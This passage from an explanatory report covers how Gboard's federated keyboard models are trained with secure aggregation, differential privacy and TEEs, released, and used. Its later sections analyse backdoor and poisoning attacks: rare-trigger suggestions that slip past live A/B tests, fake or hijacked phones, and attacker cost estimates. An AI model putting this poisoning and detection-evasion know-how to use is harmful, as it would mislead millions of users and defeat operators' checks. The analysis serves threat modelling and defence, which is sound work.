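But A might only have been slow. If its masked upload of 71 arrived after the server had rebuilt the shared masks, 25 and 40, the server could subtract them and read A's contribution. *LightSecAgg* (2021), which reviews the protocol before proposing a faster one, explains that each phone also adds a private mask to prevent this. For each phone, the other phones supply the pieces to rebuild either its private mask, if its upload counted, or its shared masks, if it dropped out, but never both.

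Google's version takes four exchanges between the phones and the server. The phones set up their secrets in the first two and upload masked updates in the third. In the fourth, they reveal what the server needs to remove the masks. If a phone drops out after the third exchange, its update still counts if enough others complete the fourth.

The work grows with the number of pairs, from 4,950 among 100 phones to 499,500 among 1,000. In practice, this growth limited Google to hundreds of phones per secure sum. For larger cohorts, the server divides the phones into groups, computes a secure sum for each group and adds the group totals in the ordinary way. A phone's update is hidden only among those of its group.

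Suliman and Leith doubted that secure aggregation would help Gboard's users. A dishonest server could fill a cohort with fake phones and subtract their known contributions to isolate one real person's update. The phones could detect this only if a trusted service verified the participants' identities, and Google would be running that service too. The objection is sound, but it assumes a more aggressive attacker than their own experiment did. They also wrote that they knew of no production system using secure aggregation, although Google was by then using it in Google Messages and Smart Text Selection.

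Papaya needed another method because its phones report at different times and cannot agree on masks with one another. Each phone chooses its own mask, sends the masked update to an ordinary server, and sends the mask to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE adds up the masks where the operator cannot see them and releases only their total, once enough phones have reported. The ordinary server subtracts that total from the sum of the masked updates to get the sum of the original updates.

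This also avoids the bottleneck of moving full updates into the TEE, which Huba and colleagues estimated would take about 6.5 seconds for 1,000 updates of 20 MB each. Each phone sends the TEE only a 16-byte seed, from which a random-number generator can produce a mask of any length. Before sending the seed, the phone checks that the TEE is running the published program. The design depends on Intel's hardware resisting tampering. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy for later work.

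### Differential privacy in Gboard

Secure aggregation hides each phone's update, but the sum of the updates can still carry information about one person into the finished model. A next-word model might learn a phrase that only one user ever typed. Differential privacy guards against this. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how Google applied it to more than twenty keyboard models.

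The phone first clips its update. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. If the length exceeds a limit C, the phone shrinks the whole update to length C:

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, C / length of Δ)

Google settled on a limit of 5 for its British English model. An update of length 20 would shrink to a quarter of its size, and an update of length 3 would not change. The phone does the clipping, so an attacker who had rewritten its software could skip this step.

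The server then adds random noise to the sum. For each parameter, the noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier and C is the limit on each phone's contribution. Google used z = 7, so with a limit of 5 the standard deviation is 35, seven times the most that one phone can contribute. This makes a single phone's effect hard to detect. But 6,500 phones whose updates all pointed the same way could contribute up to 32,500, and the noise would hardly matter.

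Google raised the number of phones per round from a few hundred to 6,500 so that it could add far more noise to hide each person's contribution without losing accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 against training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both have a ratio of phones to noise multiplier of about 930. The larger group gave similar or slightly better accuracy on more than three language tasks.

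The usual proof of differential privacy for this kind of training requires the server to choose phones uniformly at random in every round. Google could not guarantee this because phones take part only when they are charging on wi-fi, so it used an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which does not require random selection.

DP-FTRL adds noise to running totals of the updates since training began. It groups rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to the subtotal of each block. The total after seven rounds combines three noisy subtotals (rounds 1 to 4, 5 to 6, and 7) instead of seven, so noise builds up slowly over a long run.

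The resulting guarantee depends on how many times a phone takes part and how many rounds pass between those times. Google put a timer on each phone that prevents it from taking part again for a set period, between 48 and 144 hours for these models. Population size also matters, because with fewer phones the server has to return to the same ones sooner.

| Language | Estimated phones | Rounds | Timer | Fewest rounds between turns | Most turns per phone | Privacy budget (ρ) |
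|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 48 hours | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 48 hours | 212 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 144 hours | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 144 hours | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |

European Portuguese had the weakest guarantee despite the shortest training run, because it had so few phones. For US English, Google strengthened the guarantee by lengthening the timer from 48 to 144 hours and halving the number of rounds. Training the model on public web text first helped reduce the number of rounds, by about 1,000 in a test on British English.

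### What the privacy budget measures

The budget ρ comes from a form of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. Imagine two training runs that differ only in one phone, whose updates count as zero in the second run. Because of the noise, each run could produce many different models, some more probable than others. zCDP limits how far the two sets of probabilities can differ. Training satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every such pair of runs and every α greater than 1,

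D_α(P ‖ Q) ≤ ρα

where P and Q are the probability distributions of the results with and without the phone, in either order. D_α is the Rényi divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

In the simplest case, where the server releases one noisy sum and a phone contributes to it once, the privacy loss ρ is 1/(2z²), where z is the noise multiplier. A multiplier of 7 gives a ρ of about 0.01, and doubling the multiplier cuts ρ to a quarter. With the same multiplier, ρ is larger for a full training run because each contribution enters several noisy subtotals and a phone may take part several times.

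Xu and colleagues also converted their budgets to ε, the older and more familiar measure. A ρ of 0.25 corresponds to an ε of 4.49, with a failure probability of one in ten billion. Apart from that failure probability, one phone's data can make any outcome at most e^4.49, or about 89, times as likely. For European Portuguese, ε is 13.69 and the factor is about 880,000. These are worst-case limits and real leakage may be far smaller, but a limit of 880,000 guarantees very little by itself. Xu and colleagues noted that all their ρ values were below the 2.6 used by the US Census Bureau.

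The guarantee covers everything on one device, however much its owner typed. It also covers the intermediate checkpoints that phones download during training. It is weaker for someone who takes part with two phones, and it does not account for the trial runs engineers used to tune the settings.

Users also had to trust Google to add the noise, because they could not examine the program running on its servers. Secure aggregation reduces the need for trust by hiding individual updates. Google used it for only two of these models, US English and Spanish, partly because it made training notably slower.

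### Training inside TEEs

In the Gboard system that Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026, phones do nothing more after uploading their encrypted examples. Programs inside TEEs on Google's servers decrypt the examples, compute the updates and add the noise. Google had already used this approach for the simpler task of finding new words, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* explains.

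The system depends on controlling who can get the decryption keys:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log that outsiders can inspect. The policy contains the full text of the training program, along with digital fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
2. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. It checks that both the key service's software and the access policy appear in the public log.
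3. The phone encrypts its examples, ties them to that policy and uploads them.
4. When training starts, the TEE proves to the key service which software it is running. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the software matches the policy.
5. A main TEE runs the program and passes parts of the work to other TEEs after checking their software too. Only the results that the program is designed to release come out in readable form.

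A policy can also contain a privacy limit. The example in Daly and colleagues' paper sets a maximum ρ of 0.58, and the program stops with an error if it calculates a higher value. Outsiders can read the program, check how it adds noise and rebuild the software from its source code to confirm that the fingerprints match. Google can still load some settings and private data-processing steps while the program runs. Auditors cannot see these, but they can check that the published program uses them without weakening the privacy guarantee.

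If a program could repeat an old round with fresh noise after a crash, someone could compare the two results and learn more than either was meant to reveal. The TEE therefore limits how far back a program can restart. Suppose a program releases a checkpoint every 10 rounds, saves its encrypted progress after every round and fails during round 206. The TEE will let it restart from the progress saved after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because an earlier restart would release the round-200 checkpoint again.

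Each training round still uses a cohort of 6,500, but the cohort now consists of stored uploads. The program no longer has to wait for phones to be charging, and it can space out each phone's contributions as widely as the number of uploads allows.

### How the two systems compared

For a Japanese model, the older system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during the run, only 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed. 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones were more likely to be selected if they were available often or at hours when few others were.

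The TEE system collected 17.8 million uploads for the same language in about six days and used all of them. Phones rarely failed partway because they had so little to do, and the great majority of those that uploaded nothing had no suitable data. The six days cover only data collection, not training, so comparing them with the older system's 38 days overstates the gain in speed. Coverage clearly improved, because both systems needed 19.5 million contributions (3,000 rounds of 6,500), but the older one used each phone about 2.3 times on average, while the new one used each upload about 1.1 times.

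Wider coverage improves privacy because each person's data is used less often. Daly and colleagues calculated the effect for an English model after 5,000 rounds. In the older system, a phone could take part up to eight times, with at least 561 rounds between turns. In the TEE system, with 11.8 million uploads, the maximum fell to three times and the minimum gap rose to 1,822 rounds. To meet a privacy budget of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the older one would have needed 9.54.

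Google used this advantage to strengthen the privacy guarantee. In the live test of English models described earlier, people typed about as well with a third of the privacy budget (0.215 against 0.641). Daly and colleagues also claim in their summary that the new system is more accurate, but the live test showed no improvement. They tried only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist for either system.

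### The limits of TEEs

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known weaknesses. An operator who cannot read a TEE's memory may still learn something from side channels, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. For example, if a program takes longer to process longer messages, its running time reveals their length. The guarantee also assumes that the chips work as AMD and Intel intend.

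A successful break would expose more than in the older system, where an intruder could capture updates as they arrived and try to reconstruct the words behind them. The new system stores millions of people's actual examples, protected only by encryption and the TEEs. The keys expire after a set period, perhaps 30 days, but the key service enforces this only on a "best-effort basis". Google's operators can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. Hiding this would allow a stronger privacy guarantee with the same amount of noise, and Daly and colleagues list it as future work.

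People outside the company also doubt TEEs. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, published by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) dispute that TEEs reconcile AI features with private messaging. They write about encrypted chat apps, but the AI features in those apps also depend on servers processing private text inside hardware that users have to trust.

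Moving training to servers was partly meant to allow larger models, but so far it has not done so. The largest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, no more than the older system could handle. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need TEEs with graphics processors (the chips that normally train large models) and faster communication between machines.

Google is also working on combining TEEs with secure aggregation. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that does this using a new secure aggregation protocol. The system is designed for collecting statistics from phones, such as how well an on-device feature is working, and not for training models.

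## How a finished model reaches every phone and why it answers so many requests

A training run ends with a checkpoint that no phone keyboard uses yet. Engineers often have several to choose from, because they start multiple runs with different designs or settings. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey by Kairouz and colleagues, reports that the app's owner decides how to launch the chosen model, and that the procedure is usually the same whether training took place on phones or in a data centre. A model that millions of strangers helped to train therefore usually goes through no extra checks.

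### From checkpoint to release

The usual steps are:

1. Engineers evaluate the candidates, either on standard text in a data centre or on phones that took no part in training.
2. They may shrink the chosen model, as Zhang and colleagues mention in their 2023 white paper on Gboard. One method is quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. A keyboard model with 6.4 million parameters takes up about 26 MB at four bytes per parameter, but only about 6 MB at one byte.
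3. People check the model by hand.
4. The team runs a live A/B test, in which some phones use the new model and others keep the old one.
5. If the results are good, the team releases the model in stages, so that it can withdraw a bad one before it affects too many users.

Phones in the release receive the new file, and the keyboard uses it instead of the old model until a later release replaces it. For the Spanish model used in Spain, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report an ε of 8.9 at its launch in 2022, then 5.37, then 3.42, which implies at least two replacements in about two years. Xu and colleagues started training from models pre-trained on public web text, so a fault in an old production model would not automatically pass to its successor.

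### What a live test can reveal

Daly and colleagues used two measures of typing quality in the 2026 test of English models described earlier, which had 3.5 million devices in each arm. The first was words per minute. The second was the words modified ratio, the share of words that users change while typing them or afterwards, so a lower figure is better. The best new model matched the production model on both.

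Small changes in these figures matter to Google. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder*, report that users modified between 4.5% and 7% of words in the language varieties they studied, and that they considered a relative improvement of more than 0.1% significant. They had replaced an n-gram model with a neural network in the part of the keyboard that interprets taps. Their live tests gave these results:

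| Language | Users in the test | Change in words modified | Change in words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 14.00 million | −0.26% | +0.06% |
| US Spanish | 14.37 million | −1.03% | +0.39% |
| Spanish (Spain) | 3.30 million | −0.77% | +0.40% |
| British English | 1.99 million | −1.19% | +0.40% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.85 million | −0.99% | +0.59% |

The percentages are relative to the old model. A relative change of 0.1% is 45 words in every million typed if users modify 4.5% of words, and 70 if they modify 7%.

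Engineers would therefore easily notice a model that had become worse overall. If a corrupted model made users correct one extra word in every thousand, the words modified ratio would rise by 1.4% to 2.2%, more than any change in the table.

A backdoor that responds to one word in a million would add only one modified word per million even if the user corrected the text every time, far below the engineers' threshold of 45 to 70. If users accepted the planted suggestion, the ratio would not rise at all. Other standard measures have the same weakness. For example, Google also tracks the picked rate, the share of predictions that users choose, which counts a tap on a planted company name as a success.

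A/B tests also compare the new model only with the old one, so they would not reveal a fault that both share. To find a rare backdoor before release, engineers would need to try the right phrase by hand or use a check designed for that purpose.

### Three meanings of redeployment

A federated model can go back into use in three ways, and only one of them directly changes what all its users see.

During on-device training, the server sends each new checkpoint to the next cohort of phones. A run of 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round involves about 19.5 million downloads. The phones train the checkpoint in the background and do not use it for live predictions. Kairouz and colleagues call this separation crucial because a badly configured run can produce a model that makes bad predictions. If an attacker corrupted the checkpoint in round 500, the damage would affect users' suggestions only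 if it survived the remaining rounds and the checks before release. In Gboard's newest system, phones no longer need these checkpoints because servers do the training.

At release, one chosen model goes to the people who use the feature, including those whose phones took no part in training it. A corrupted model could then start to affect what they type.

A team can also reuse a federated model for another feature or to build another model. Gboard's Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a phrase, uses the next-word model without any retraining. Xu and colleagues trained their Spanish model for longer partly for this reason. By round 1,240, it was about as good at next-word prediction as the previous model, but Smart Compose kept improving after that. The share of words for which it offered a suggestion was 4.23% above the previous model's at round 1,240 and 9.51% above it at round 1,900.

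Google has also converted federated neural networks into n-gram models that the older keyboard software could use. In both cases, a fault in the federated model could affect a feature that the model was not mainly trained for.

### How small federated models help tune a large one

The proofreading model in Gboard is much too large for Google's existing federated systems to train. Instead, Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a small federated model to help choose the larger model's training data (*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, 2025). In their 2025 post, Xu and Zhang call a small model used this way a "buttress module".

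The team first used large language models to turn public web text into more than 100 million documents that resembled phone conversations. They sorted these into 20,000 clusters by meaning and took ten documents from each, which gave about two million short examples. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, then added the kinds of grammar mistakes people make and tried to correct them. The team kept an example only if the correction matched the original. This removed about 40% and left about 1.2 million pairs, each with a faulty sentence and its correct version. The team also used simple rules to add typing slips, such as missing or swapped letters, to the faulty sentences.

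These sentences might still differ from what people type. To estimate how well each one matched, the team scored its correct version with two small language models of about 8 million parameters each. They trained the first on public web text, then trained a copy of it further on users' data through federated learning with differential privacy. A sentence probably resembles phone typing if the second model assigns it a much higher probability than the first does.

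The team turned the two scores into a weight:

w = 0.01 + 1.99 × σ(40.64 S_f − 30.44 S_p − 1.59)

S_f is the average log probability that the federated model gives to the words in the sentence, and S_p is the same average for the public model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the weight always lies between 0.01 and 2.

Suppose the federated model gives the words in a sentence a typical probability of 5% (S_f = −3.0), while the public model gives them 1.5% (S_p = −4.2). The weight is then 1.97. If the federated model gave them only 1.8% (S_f = −4.0), the weight would be 0.01.

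Zhang and colleagues used live tests of ten earlier error-correction models to choose the weights 40.64, −30.44 and −1.59, so that weighted scores on test sentences would predict how users had responded to those models. They then checked the weights on five other models. The average prediction error was about 40% lower than without weights, but it varied so much from case to case that this is weak evidence of a real improvement.

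The team applied the weights to the test sentences when scoring new models. They also used them to filter the synthetic training sentences, removing those with a weight below 1, which was about half. They first trained Gemini Nano, a smaller Google model with billions of parameters, on all the synthetic data, then on a mixture of older data and the synthetic sentences they had kept.

In a live test, this raised measures such as how often users clicked on and accepted corrections by 2.47% to 7.18% over a model trained only on the older data. The federated model's contribution can't be isolated from this test, because the team also added new data and changed the training order.

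Their offline tests isolate the effect of removing the low-weight sentences. On the older test set, the share of first-choice corrections that another language model judged acceptable rose from 69.22% to 70.48%. On the synthetic test set, it fell slightly, from 86.04% to 85.78%. The federated model made at most a modest difference in these tests. It generated none of the training sentences, so someone who corrupted it could affect which sentences the team kept but could not insert new ones.

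### One model for many users

Xu and colleagues trained separate Gboard models for different combinations of language and country. By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 of these models in at least seven languages and 15 countries, according to Xu and Zhang. Google trained a single Spanish model on phones across Latin America and launched it in Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela.

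Many users of a model never help to train it. In the older system's Japanese run, less than a quarter of the available phones contributed. Phones that never met the charging and Wi-Fi conditions did not count as available, though their owners could still use the finished model.

Google does not need many phones to train a model, but it wants the model to benefit as many people as possible. In their 2025 post, Xu and Zhang wrote that Gboard's small and large models together improve typing for "billions of users". Download counts don't show precisely how many people use Gboard. Android Central's *Gboard hits 10 billion downloads* points out that 10 billion is about twice the number of active smartphones in the world, so the count must include many repeat installations and old phones.

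### How often the keyboard runs its model

Typing on a small screen is inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues' decoder paper cites an error rate of 8% to 9% per letter without correction. Gboard's decoder, the software that works out which words a user meant, therefore combines the position of each tap with a language model's estimate of which words are likely.

The decoder first generates candidate words using the model's probabilities for what might follow the earlier text. It then uses the model again to rerank the best candidates before the user commits to a word. The model affects automatic corrections and word completions as well as next-word suggestions, so it can change someone's text even if they never tap a suggestion.

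Two calls per word is a low estimate. In the 2024 version, the decoder runs the model when the user is about to start a word, and may run it again after each tap because people often miss the space bar or hit a letter just above it. Someone who wants "how many" may type "howmany" or "hownmany", so the decoder has to allow for the possibility that "how" was a complete word and calculate what could follow it.

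To keep the keyboard fast, the engineers limited the check for spacing mistakes to one extra call to the model per tap, made only when the possible word is likely enough. A five-letter word can therefore need up to six calls in the first stage alone, one at the start and one for each letter. People who swipe across the keys don't make these spacing mistakes, so swiping doesn't need the extra calls.

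### An estimate of daily use

The following figures are an illustration, because Google has not published the number of words people type or the number of times its keyboard models run. Suppose that one billion people type 500 words a day and the keyboard calls its model twice per word:

1,000,000,000 users × 500 words × 2 calls = 1 trillion calls a day

Users would type 500 billion words a day. If one word in a million triggered a planted behaviour, people would type the trigger 500,000 times a day. Calling the model more often per word would raise the number of calls but not the number of times people type the trigger, which depends only on the number of words typed.

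The figure of 500,000 is too high for an attack on a single language, because a billion people do not share one Gboard language model. The table combines real user numbers for smaller groups, taken from the live tests, with the same assumptions of 500 words and two calls.

| Group | Users or devices | Words a day | Model calls a day | Trigger typed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 billion | 500 billion | 1 trillion | 500,000 |
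| US Spanish test, 2024 | 14.37 million | 7.2 billion | 14.4 billion | 7,200 |
| One arm of the English test, 2026 | 3.5 million | 1.75 billion | 3.5 billion | 1,750 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) test, 2024 | 0.85 million | 425 million | 850 million | 425 |

A model released to everyone who types in one of these languages would reach at least as many people as the test did, and probably more. A trigger this rare could come up more than a thousand times a day in one arm of the English test and still change the averages too little for engineers to notice.

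The assumption of 500 words a day is the weakest part of the estimate. In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers typed an average of 36.2 words per minute. At that speed, 500 words take about 14 minutes, which is plausible for a day's typing. But the volunteers were copying text in an online test, so the study didn't measure how much they normally type. If the true average were 100 words a day, every figure for words, calls and triggers would fall to a fifth of its value.

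The last column shows how often people type the trigger, not how often an attack succeeds. The planted word would still have to rank above the other candidates, and the user might ignore or correct it.

### What the company can see

Google cannot look through a log of these calls on its servers, because Gboard's small language models run on the phone. In their 2024 post, Xu and Zhang say this makes responses faster and improves privacy. According to Google's *Gboard* listing in Apple's App Store, the iPhone version sends searches, voice input and usage statistics to Google, but nothing else the user types.

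Google says on its help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* that federated learning does not send the company the text people speak or type. This statement applies to training on phones, but not to the newer system, in which phones upload encrypted examples.

Google can therefore learn from usage statistics that people changed 5% of their words without learning which ones. If a released model started making a strange suggestion after a rare phrase, Google would have no central record of requests in which to look for it. It would have to rely on users' complaints or its own tests.

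A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so it can normally log the inputs and outputs and investigate them later. Some companies choose to give this up. Daly and colleagues name Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing as systems that run large language models on servers inside TEEs or similar protected hardware.

Companies can also count requests to their servers. When Google announced that its Gemini app had reached one billion monthly users, it said that Gemini generated more than 150 million images a day. In the illustration above, a billion keyboard users would produce more than 6,000 model calls for each of those images. This compares only the number of requests, since an image takes far more computation than a word suggestion. To get an equally reliable figure for Gboard, Google would need phones to count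 their own model calls and report the totals.

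## What attackers could gain and what resources they would need

A corrupted keyboard model could reach millions of people, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could go undetected in the tests companies normally run before release. An attacker who wants money would need the attack to earn more than it cost and more than the same effort would earn elsewhere. Attackers who have political motives or enjoy causing trouble may not care about profit.

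### Motives and the products they fit

| Aim | Product it fits | Type of attack | Among the federated products described earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a brand or slogan | Word suggestions | Backdoor | Yes |
| Spread a political slant | Word suggestions | Backdoor | Yes |
| Get spam or fraud past a filter | Message filter | Backdoor, or a general loosening of the filter | No |
| Mislabel a person or subject | Photo classifier | Backdoor | No |
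| Damage a rival's product | Any | Untargeted | Yes |
| Vandalism | Any | Either | Yes |

The usual example of what an attacker could gain from a keyboard model is product promotion. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020) suggests that an attacker could force word completion to offer a brand name, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention unwanted advertisements appearing among the keyboard's suggestions. This requires a backdoor, because a keyboard that offered the brand everywhere would fail its tests.

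A little-known company has the most to gain from free promotion, but its name is unlikely to be in the model's small vocabulary, so the attacker would first have to get the name added. A slogan made of common words avoids this problem.

To introduce a political slant, an attacker could use a candidate's name as the trigger and plant an insult or a word of praise. Users would share screenshots of a crude insult, so the company would quickly learn of it. A mild slant might last until the next release, but each suggestion would have less effect. Enthoven and Al-Ars also imagine a photo model that classes pictures of a political figure as inappropriate. If an app automatically hid such pictures, the attacker could censor them, but no company is known to have launched a photo classifier trained on users' phones.

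Spammers have the most direct financial motive, since they profit from messages that reach people. They could plant a backdoor that makes a spam filter accept any message with a certain phrase, or try to make the filter more lenient in general. Fraudsters could do the same to a model that flags suspicious payments, although the federated fraud detectors mentioned earlier connect a few banks rather than millions of phones.

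A competitor would want an untargeted attack. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), a group of university researchers and two members of Google's federated learning team, consider such attacks a significant threat to real products. In their example, honest training on a handwriting task reaches about 85% accuracy, and an attack lowers it to between 78% and 82%. They argue that a competitor could profit from the difference, and that the victim might never notice because it would not know that 85% was possible.

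Sabotage by a rival is more plausible against a new feature than an established one. Google would notice in its live tests if a new Gboard model was several points worse than the current one, and would not release it. The rival could at best hope to keep the new model from improving on the current one. A company large enough to gain customers from a slightly worse Gboard would also have a lot to lose if anyone traced the attack to it.

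Vandals could plant an obscene suggestion or just try to make the model worse. They don't need to make money or keep the attack secret, and they would probably want people to notice it.

### What attackers have done to other learning systems

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Elie Bursztein (2018) describes real attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, which was not federated. He writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter will learn to accept them. He calls this form of data poisoning model skewing. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers needed only email accounts to send their false reports, but Bursztein does not say how many they used and gives no evidence that the attempts worked.

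In the laboratory, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. A more focused version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. SpamBayes was not federated. On a keyboard with 14 million phones, 1% would be 140,000 phones.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of vandalism. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests, because some of the worst posts came from people telling it to repeat their words, which required no learning. Tay was also not federated, and it had no release step between learning and posting. A Gboard model that learned the same phrases would still have to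 pass tests before it reached users.

Vandals have also organised in large numbers. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores, according to Bursztein. In a similar campaign against a keyboard trained with federated learning, volunteers would use their own genuine phones, at no cost to the organisers. Five thousand volunteers would be 0.035% of 14.37 million users.

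The closest precedent for planting a brand in a keyboard is the manipulation of search suggestions, the phrases a search engine offers while someone types. Search engines choose these phrases largely by how often people have searched for them. The suggestions don't come from federated learning, since the search company has every query on its own servers. In *Game of Missuggestions*, Wang, Mi and colleagues collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo over three months in 2017 and built a detector for manipulated ones. It flagged 0.48% of Google's suggestions, 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. In a manual check of 1,000 results, about 95% of its findings were correct.

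On Google, manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones. Lending was the most affected category, with 4.13% of suggestions manipulated. Many of the manipulated lending suggestions promoted payday loans, which Google did not allow in its search advertisements. At least a fifth of all the manipulation promoted underground business such as gambling sites and malware. So some of the people who pay for planted suggestions are advertisers that legal ad sellers reject.

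Wang and colleagues also bought the service. The provider hired people around the United States to search for the chosen phrase on Google, click through to the researchers' website and follow a link there. The site received an average of 5.4 visits a day, or about 160 a month, from 102 computers. Within a month the phrase was first in Google's list of suggestions, so a small group of people could change what a search engine suggested to others.

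AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that some companies pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to search for chosen terms until an embarrassing autocomplete suggestion no longer appears.

### What a planted suggestion would have to earn

An attacker's expected return can be written as:

return = p × (N × v × T) − C − L

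N is the reach, the number of times a day that users see the planted output, and v is what each viewing is worth to the attacker. T is the number of days until the company discovers the problem or replaces the model. C is the cost of the attack, and L is the expected loss from being caught. The chance of success, p, matters because the attacker pays C whether or not the attack works. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, but the attacker can profit only if the backdoor is also in the checkpoint that engineers choose to release.

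As an illustration, suppose a keyboard model has 14.37 million users, the number in the US Spanish test, and each user types 500 words a day. An attacker wants his brand to appear after a certain phrase. Suppose the brand always appears there, each appearance is worth one cent to him, and the backdoor lasts 180 days.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker who sends manipulated updates could in practice control at most about 0.01% of the phones. Here that would be 1,437 phones, which they estimate would cost about $25 each. This example assumes that the attacker also employs one engineer for six months at $150,000 a year and that the attack has a 50% chance of working. It ignores the risk of punishment.

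| | Trigger: 1 in a million words | Trigger: 1 in 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances per day | 7,200 | 72,000 |
| Appearances in 180 days | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| Value at one cent each | $12,960 | $129,600 |
| Cost of phones | $35,925 | $35,925 |
| Cost of engineer | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Result if the attack works | −$97,965 | +$18,675 |
| Expected result at even odds | −$104,445 | −$46,125 |

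The rarer trigger loses money even if everything goes right. The more common one makes a small profit if the attack works, but is not profitable on average if the attack has only a 50% chance of working. It would still affect only 10 words per million, too few to stand out in Gboard's live tests. A trigger several times as common could be profitable in theory, but hundreds of thousands of people a day might then see the strange suggestion and complain about it.

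One cent is probably too high, because advertisers pay for displays that people can click to reach a shop, while a keyboard suggestion only inserts a word into a message. At a tenth of a cent, the attacker would bring in $12,960 from the more common trigger and lose as much as the table shows for the rarer one.

The calculation is of little use for attackers who don't need a profit. A government that wanted to influence an election could easily afford $110,925, and would judge the attack by its political effect and how embarrassing it would be to get caught. Cost would also be a weak barrier for smaller languages. Google trained its European Portuguese model on an estimated 830,000 phones, and 0.01% of these is 83 phones, which would cost about $2,100. Fewer people would see the result, but that might suit an attacker interested in one country.

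### Cheaper routes to the same end

If an advertisement costs one cent to display, the attacker could buy about 11 million displays for the same $110,925. That is more than eight times as many as the rarer trigger would give him and nearly as many as the more common one would, without the risk of a failed attack. He could also start the same day, choose his audience and include a link.

An advertiser that Google refuses, such as a payday lender in 2017, could pay for manipulated search suggestions instead. The three American services that Wang and colleagues list charged $370 a month, $1,200 a month and a fixed $2,500. Six months of the $370 service would cost $2,220, about 2% of the cost of the keyboard attack. Chinese services for search engines such as Baidu charged $1 to $20 a day.

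Even at these prices, customers may not have earned their money back. Wang and colleagues estimated that a promoted site earned an average of $95 a month per keyword. If the cheapest American service charged $370 for a single keyword, a customer with an average keyword would have lost money, though customers could choose more profitable ones. Providers still had estimated revenues of up to $569,000 a week.

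Someone who can put software on other people's phones has even better options. SlopAds, an advertising fraud that the security company HUMAN uncovered, used at least 224 apps with over 38 million downloads from Google Play. Digiday reported that at its peak it produced about 2.3 billion bid requests a day. A bid request offers advertisers a chance to show an advertisement, and many do not lead to a sale. If one in 10,000 requests led to a sale, SlopAds would have sold 230,000 advertisements a day, more than three times the number of appearances of the more common trigger.

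Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that an attacker would need skilled engineers to keep his code working, because Google frequently changes its training software and the models it trains. Those engineers could instead change an app's behaviour directly, with the same effect on the infected phones as a corrupted model. They could also steal passwords, click on advertisements, commit bank fraud or lock the phones for ransom.

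This argument is limited because an attacker can use the same phones for more than one purpose. A phone that clicks on advertisements could also send false updates, so an attacker who already runs a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, would not have to pay for phones again. The attacker would still have to pay engineers and would risk drawing Google's attention to the existing business. A malicious app affects only the people who install it, while a corrupted model would also reach users whose phones are clean, so an attacker who wants to influence those users could not do so by stealing passwords through an app.

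### Phone farms, emulators and botnets

An attacker could buy phones and run them as a phone farm. Model poisoning would also require rooting them, which means removing the restrictions that stop owners from changing a phone's software. Emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer, cost far less, but they lack genuine phone hardware, and device attestation is meant to detect that.

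Rented devices are often of limited use to an attacker. The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet that mostly infected smart TVs and set-top boxes, offered unlimited use of victims' internet connections for $1,400 a month, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026). Customers could route their traffic through these connections but did not get control of the devices. An attacker could use the service to make a thousand fake phones in one building appear to be in a thousand homes, but not to make them pass device attestation.

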